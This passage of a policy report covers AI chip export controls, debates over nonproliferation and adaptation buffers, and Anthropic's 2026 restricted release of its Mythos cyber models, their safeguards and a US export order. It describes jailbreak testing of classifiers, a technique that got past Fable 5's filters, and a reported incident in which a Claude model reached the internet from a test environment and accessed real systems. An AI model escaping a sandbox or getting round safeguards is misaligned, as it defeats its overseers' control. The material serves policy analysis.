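Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Singapore-based Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

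It is unclear what Nvidia knew. In November, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the company had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Its board announced a new committee on the day the specialists sent their letter.

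Nobody has established how many chips reached China, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) stresses. In the nuclear system, by contrast, inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they measure. The licences and inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed would provide a similar check for chips.

The Commerce Department tightened its rules in November. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. This was likely to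 hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

The rule on data centres deals with remote use, a problem that uranium does not pose. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without anyone smuggling it. A location check would not detect this, because the chip is where it should be, so officials have to know who the data centre's customers are.

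### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even perfect enforcement would leave another difficulty. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI could help terrorists, that some will try to use it, and that society is not ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects their remedy because it confuses two targets. A government that wants to know who is building the strongest models is tracking the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach every year, so it can concentrate on a few enormous projects. If it wants to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox, it has to control a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to reach once someone has achieved it.

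Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI develops this way, and that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later.

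In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra computing adds, they used three families of Llama models, within each of which Meta had used the same methods with different amounts of computing. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing. Frontier models also improved by about 0.297 points a year more than their extra computing explained. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing needed a year earlier, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

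If a training run costs $100 million, the computing needed to match its result falls sixfold each year, and the price of computing stays the same, matching that result will cost about $2.8 million after two years and $77,000 after four.

The estimate is very uncertain. Figures for the three Llama families range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a threefold yearly gain, and says a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

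| Yearly gain | Cost after two years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | $34 million | $12 million |
| 3-fold (earlier estimate) | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 6-fold (central estimate of 2025) | $2.8 million | $77,000 |
| 6-fold, with cheaper hardware as well | $1.6 million | $27,000 |

These sums cover only the computing for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that large-scale training also takes talented researchers, so a terrorist group with $77,000 could not simply train such a model itself. But it wouldn't need to if a company somewhere trained one and published the weights. Running a model is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first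 ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in less than two years.

Falling costs also undermine regulation based on computing power. To keep covering models as capable as today's, an agency like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed would have to cut its threshold to about a sixth of its previous level every year. Each cut would bring in more developers, many of them small companies and universities. If the agency kept the threshold fixed, it would still cover the strongest models, as OpenAI's leaders wanted, but it would miss new models that are as dangerous as older regulated ones and take less computing power to train.

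Toner's objection therefore weakens the 2025 strategy's plan against terrorists more than it weakens Amodei's main reason for chip controls. She calls export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but considers them much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in the largest training clusters.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

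Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. Developers can use what the best closed models do now to predict which capabilities attackers will soon have. To defend against cyberattacks, operators of power and water systems could improve their security, and software companies could build the newest models' abilities into defensive tools. To defend against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for DNA, stockpile masks, improve disease monitoring, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in either field.

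She does not oppose every restriction. Keeping the strongest models private for months or years and testing that reveals a danger earlier both lengthen the buffer. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

Toner read Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to stop the spread of such models indefinitely. But they also wrote that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They and Toner therefore disagree mostly about where to put the effort. When Toner questioned other supporters of non-proliferation in conversation, they often turned out to want a delay of a year or two. She advised them to say so, because the public hears a call for permanent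 and intrusive controls.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also prefer resilience, but Kapoor expects less from delay. In June 2026 he gave five reasons why advanced AI would probably keep spreading despite American restrictions:

- Efforts to prevent distillation had not widened the gap between open and closed models, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers.
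- Chinese companies had made real improvements in training, and cutting them off from American models might push them to innovate more.
- When one developer shows that something is possible, others know what to aim for and catch up quickly, as they did with reasoning models and coding agents.
- People can improve a finished model without a large training run, by fine-tuning it, giving it more computing time for each task, or writing better software around it.
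- The main training methods are widely understood, and outsiders can infer a laboratory's plans from the jobs it advertises.

The argument from distillation is the easiest to answer, because the failure of past measures does not mean that stricter ones would fail. The point about finished models is harder for supporters of restriction to answer, because people could make existing models more dangerous even if no company ever published another. Toner acknowledges that this is a problem for her plan too. If someone found a technique that suddenly made public models much better at hacking, defenders would have no buffer.

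Kapoor thinks that restrictions can give defenders at most a few months, which they should use to find and fix weaknesses with the best AI systems. An American lead over China makes software safer only if someone uses it to do this work. This kind of resilience also protects against every attacker, whether the attacker's model is open or closed, American or Chinese.

### How much a short delay is worth

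Supporters of restriction can accept that models will spread and still argue that a delay of a few months matters, depending on how long defences take to build. Suppose the defences take two years, a capability spreads to attackers four months after it first appears, and the chance of a serious attack is 1% each month from then until the defences are finished. That leaves 20 dangerous months and an 18% chance of an attack. If restrictions delay the spread by another six months, the chance drops to 13%.

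If the defences took only three months, they would be ready before the capability spread, and further delay would achieve nothing. If they took ten years, the same six months would reduce the chance only from 69% to 67%. A short delay is therefore most valuable where defenders can finish in a year or two. Frequently updated software may need less time. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that power and water systems can run for years or decades on unrepaired software, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the original supplier has closed. For such systems, a few months' delay would help only if operators used it to start work they would otherwise have put off.

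Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to new weapons, but they have no experience with machines more capable than humans. She is much less confident that adaptation would work if people lost control of such machines. Someone who fears loss of control most could accept her whole argument about falling costs and still want to limit who can build frontier AI.

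## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic tried to give defenders the kind of adaptation buffer Toner described. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

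Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners. Seven are large technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), and two, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell security products. The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model's price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

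### The evidence Anthropic published

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser. They focused on zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

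Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked Mythos Preview to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then screened out trivial findings.

One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, that computer reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A report could crash OpenBSD if its start counted as both before a gap and after everything received so far. This was possible because the numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around, like a car's odometer, and OpenBSD did not check that the start was in the expected range. A start about 2³¹ places away passed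 both tests. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. The thousand runs that found the flaw cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The change was greater for exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this, and thought the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, other developers would probably produce models with the same ability without trying to.

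Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic would not describe them. Instead, it published a hash (a short code computed from a document) for some reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can check whether it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had already written the report when it published the hash, but not that its unpublished findings are correct.

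The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model still could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

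### Why defenders should go first

Anthropic's reasoning began with the expectation that the capability would spread. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also reasoned that repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one. Someone has to confirm the flaw, report it, and write and test a patch, which users then have to install. Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. An attacker with the same model can skip these steps. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could exploit flaws while defenders were still repairing them, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start early.

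Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they cited as a precedent the automated flaw-finding tools that became standard for defenders. But they expected a dangerous period first, in which attackers might gain more if developers released such models carelessly.

A head start protects against a flaw only if someone finds and fixes it, and the machine's owner installs the patch, before the head start ends. The announcement also showed rival developers what was possible, which is one reason Kapoor gave for expecting capabilities to spread.

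### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

The programme found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By July, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

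Anthropic publishes more detail about its own search of open-source software. The May figures below come from its update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The figures include some flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
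|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this review, so some of those may be false alarms.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported. That estimate is probably too high, because many reports were recent and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Even so, the backlog grew throughout the period when defenders were supposed to be getting ahead. By May, some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

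Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the findings are also less serious than Anthropic suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Anthropic had reported that experts it hired agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may judge severity better because they know which parts of their software an attacker can reach, but they also have a reason to play down flaws in their own work.

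In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the company's dashboard. Over 1,600 entries were duplicates. Garrity had predicted duplicates if reports waited too long and other people found the same flaws.

By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, the company launched OSS Scanner in October, which sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up. This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had published 34 such reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity,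 and had yet to assess the other nine.

Companies that were repairing their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. The head start therefore helped organisations most when they had paid staff who could change the code themselves. For open-source software, funding maintainers might have helped more than providing a better model, but Anthropic's initial donations were only 4% of the value of the credits it offered.

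### Wider access

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyberattack tasks, and released a public version called Fable 5. A US government order soon interrupted access to both.

In October the company merged Glasswing with an existing programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Todd describes what each allows:

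- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, taking malicious software apart and confirming flaws. Small security firms, regional hospitals, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access also allows penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply.
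- Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

Anthropic tested these access levels on simulated attacks. Its safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time and blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access. They blocked none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same number as without safeguards. At that level, protection against misuse depends mostly on choosing trustworthy customers and monitoring what they do.

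### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also cut the price to $10 and $50 per million tokens.

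Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with overly broad filters rather than delay it. For the time being, Opus 4.8 would answer most biology and chemistry questions in its place. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic later loosened the filters in a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which passes cybersecurity requests to another model less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

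On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it declared its new safeguards robust enough. It cited more than 1,000 hours of testing in which outsiders, competing for rewards, found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request), though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and hoped to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch them in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

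Another safeguard applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic explained in the system card, its technical report on the model, that recent models could speed up their own development. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

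OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* associates the invisible guardrails with distillation. But the system card passage quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) lists distillation among the safeguards that users could see. Both measures hindered competitors, but they are distinct, because a person can ask for help with training a model without copying Claude's answers.

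The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that few users would notice but worried about those who help to spread and understand AI. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

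Anthropic backed down and apologised late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It would now openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8, even if that meant Fable 5 turned down more of them. A hidden safeguard is harder to evade because the person it targets may not know it is there, but it gives every other user a reason to doubt the answers. This one also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, which made it harder for outsiders to trust the safety reason.

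### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by releasing its model to everyone and relaxing the safeguards for people it had vetted. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access. The public version of GPT-5.5 has the ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals, and a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least.

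OpenAI illustrated the differences between the three versions with a published flaw in web software. The public version would not write an exploit for it. The version for verified defenders wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. Defenders also could not use that version to steal passwords or spread malicious software. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live site and tested it on a practice server.

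OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It was therefore restricting what people could do with a public model, whereas Anthropic at first restricted the model itself. Neowin contrasted Anthropic's release to a few chosen companies with OpenAI's offer of an earlier cyber model to thousands of developers. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the two companies' approaches were very similar.

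OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe, and some sceptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious. But GPT-5.5 was less useful to attackers than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, and put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The outcome of OpenAI's release therefore can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in the same way.

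### Whether the danger was publicity

Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-2, faced suspicion that it was calling its model dangerous to advertise it. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details.

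Epoch AI's analysis supports part of this. Glasswing's partners may have found so many flaws because they spent far more on looking, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a whole operating system. In curl, which developers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. Its clearer advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Epoch AI still found that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, and concluded that the danger wasn't just hype.

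The programmer Simon Willison also thought the restriction was justified, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But he looked up OpenBSD's patch for the flaw Anthropic described and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers with no stake in Anthropic's marketing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux operating system, said AI-written reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to real, and curl's Daniel Stenberg was spending hours a day on them. Willison considered extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", although he did not have access himself. Two months later, however, he objected to the hidden safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5.

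VulnCheck raises another doubt. By November it had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been exploited. Todd reports that about 1% of AI-discovered flaws are exploited, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. These figures suggest that attackers had little use for most of what Anthropic found. They are weaker evidence about the danger of a public release, because attackers did not have Mythos Preview, and the fear was that they would use it to find new flaws themselves and turn them into exploits cheaply.

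### Who was chosen, and how

All eleven launch partners were based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation were large companies. A small security firm, or a hospital in another country, had weaker tools to defend itself than its largest suppliers had. Anthropic could rightly reply that a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who uses their software, but such a repair does not fix programs an organisation has written for itself or mistakes in its network setup.

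Anthropic conceded in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. It expanded access that month to more countries and industries, but small firms and individual researchers could not apply for Mythos models until October, six months after the announcement. By then the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had made a comparable capability freely available, so for many of them the head start was largely gone.

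The selection rules were vague at first. In April Anthropic named the launch partners but described the others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and that all had to meet its security requirements. That rule sensibly directs a scarce resource to where a failure would do most harm, but it also favours large organisations. The October levels make it much clearer to applicants who qualifies. Anthropic's current guidance opens Defense Access to independent researchers and people who hunt software flaws for rewards. The company still decides each case itself, or with the US government for the highest level of access, which may worry a foreign electricity company that has to reveal its weaknesses to apply.

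### Use inside the company

A company that withholds a model from customers for safety can still use it, which gives the company an advantage over everyone it excludes. Anthropic had been searching open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview since February, two months before the public knew of the model, according to a May copy of its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Its scientists also used Mythos 5 to design proteins and estimated that this made parts of their drug research about ten times faster, while most outside biologists who asked Fable 5 for help got answers from Opus 4.8.

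Some of this use was necessary, because Anthropic could not have found flaws or tested safeguards without running the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially. The AI Security Institute and Glasswing's partners could test the model directly. But Anthropic chose which private organisations got access, and independent researchers could not repeat its experiments.

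Internal use can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists a 30 July notice about three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Limits on customers would not have prevented these incidents, which happened during the company's own evaluations. Preventing such incidents requires better isolation of the tests, and perhaps outside inspection of how a company uses models it considers too dangerous to sell.

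## The US government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic had decided for itself who could use its Mythos models and which safeguards Fable 5 needed. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government overruled both decisions. Customers lost access to both models that night, and most waited almost three weeks to get it back.

### A voluntary scheme without a procedure

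On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers show the government their strongest models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide how capable at cyber tasks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

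The White House had first proposed 90 days and postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, so there was no agreed procedure when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

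That account comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which also reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

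### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

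Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. If they are right, this technique added almost no risk. Fable 5 could still have been unsafe, because a small hole in its safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access.

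### Export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on the department's own regulations, which let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

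Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both steps were new. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. No one abroad received the weights of Fable 5. Customers sent requests to Anthropic's service and got answers, and the department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner.

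The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Anthropic therefore had to shut out users such as a French engineer in Chicago, along with many of its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude through a company's internal tool without logging in to Claude themselves, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses would have to trace this indirect access too. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

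A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 act requires, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume.

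### The return of the two models

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back online first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, which made some sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted filters.

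The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

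The dispute had shown that there was no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government could still disagree with the score, but it would have to specify which part it disputed.

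### OpenAI's turn

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

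OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, got access on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said its strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits. But it said that in trials on two browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack without assembling a complete one by itself. OpenAI objected to making such government approval a lasting practice, arguing that it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. The wider release followed in July.

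OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government switched off a competitor's product. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and an official confirmed that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The executive order had disclaimed such a requirement less than a month earlier.

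### The argument for a government decision

The strongest reason to involve the government is that a private company would otherwise be judging its own product. Within a week, Anthropic went from calling all existing safeguards inadequate to approving its own, while it was competing with OpenAI for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a conscientious company in that position may be too optimistic. If several companies decide separately, the least cautious one sets the risk for everyone (the unilateralist's curse), and only a government can bind all of them.

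A government can also weigh secret intelligence that a company testing its own safeguards would not have, such as evidence that a foreign spy agency is trying to get hold of a model or that a weakness in a power grid has not been fixed. An official told Axios that the administration wanted time to make sure its national security systems were hardened before models this strong came out. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, and few people would leave decisions about nuclear weapons to their manufacturers.

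Anthropic accepts much of this. In its statement on the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how officials had used the power.

Secret evidence makes such a process harder to design, though not impossible. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The government may have known more, but if so, outsiders could not tell whether it had acted on good intelligence or reacted hastily to Amazon's call. The four members of Congress suggested one remedy when they offered to meet officials in a classified session. Legislators or judges with security clearance could examine the evidence without making it public.

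### The security experts' letter

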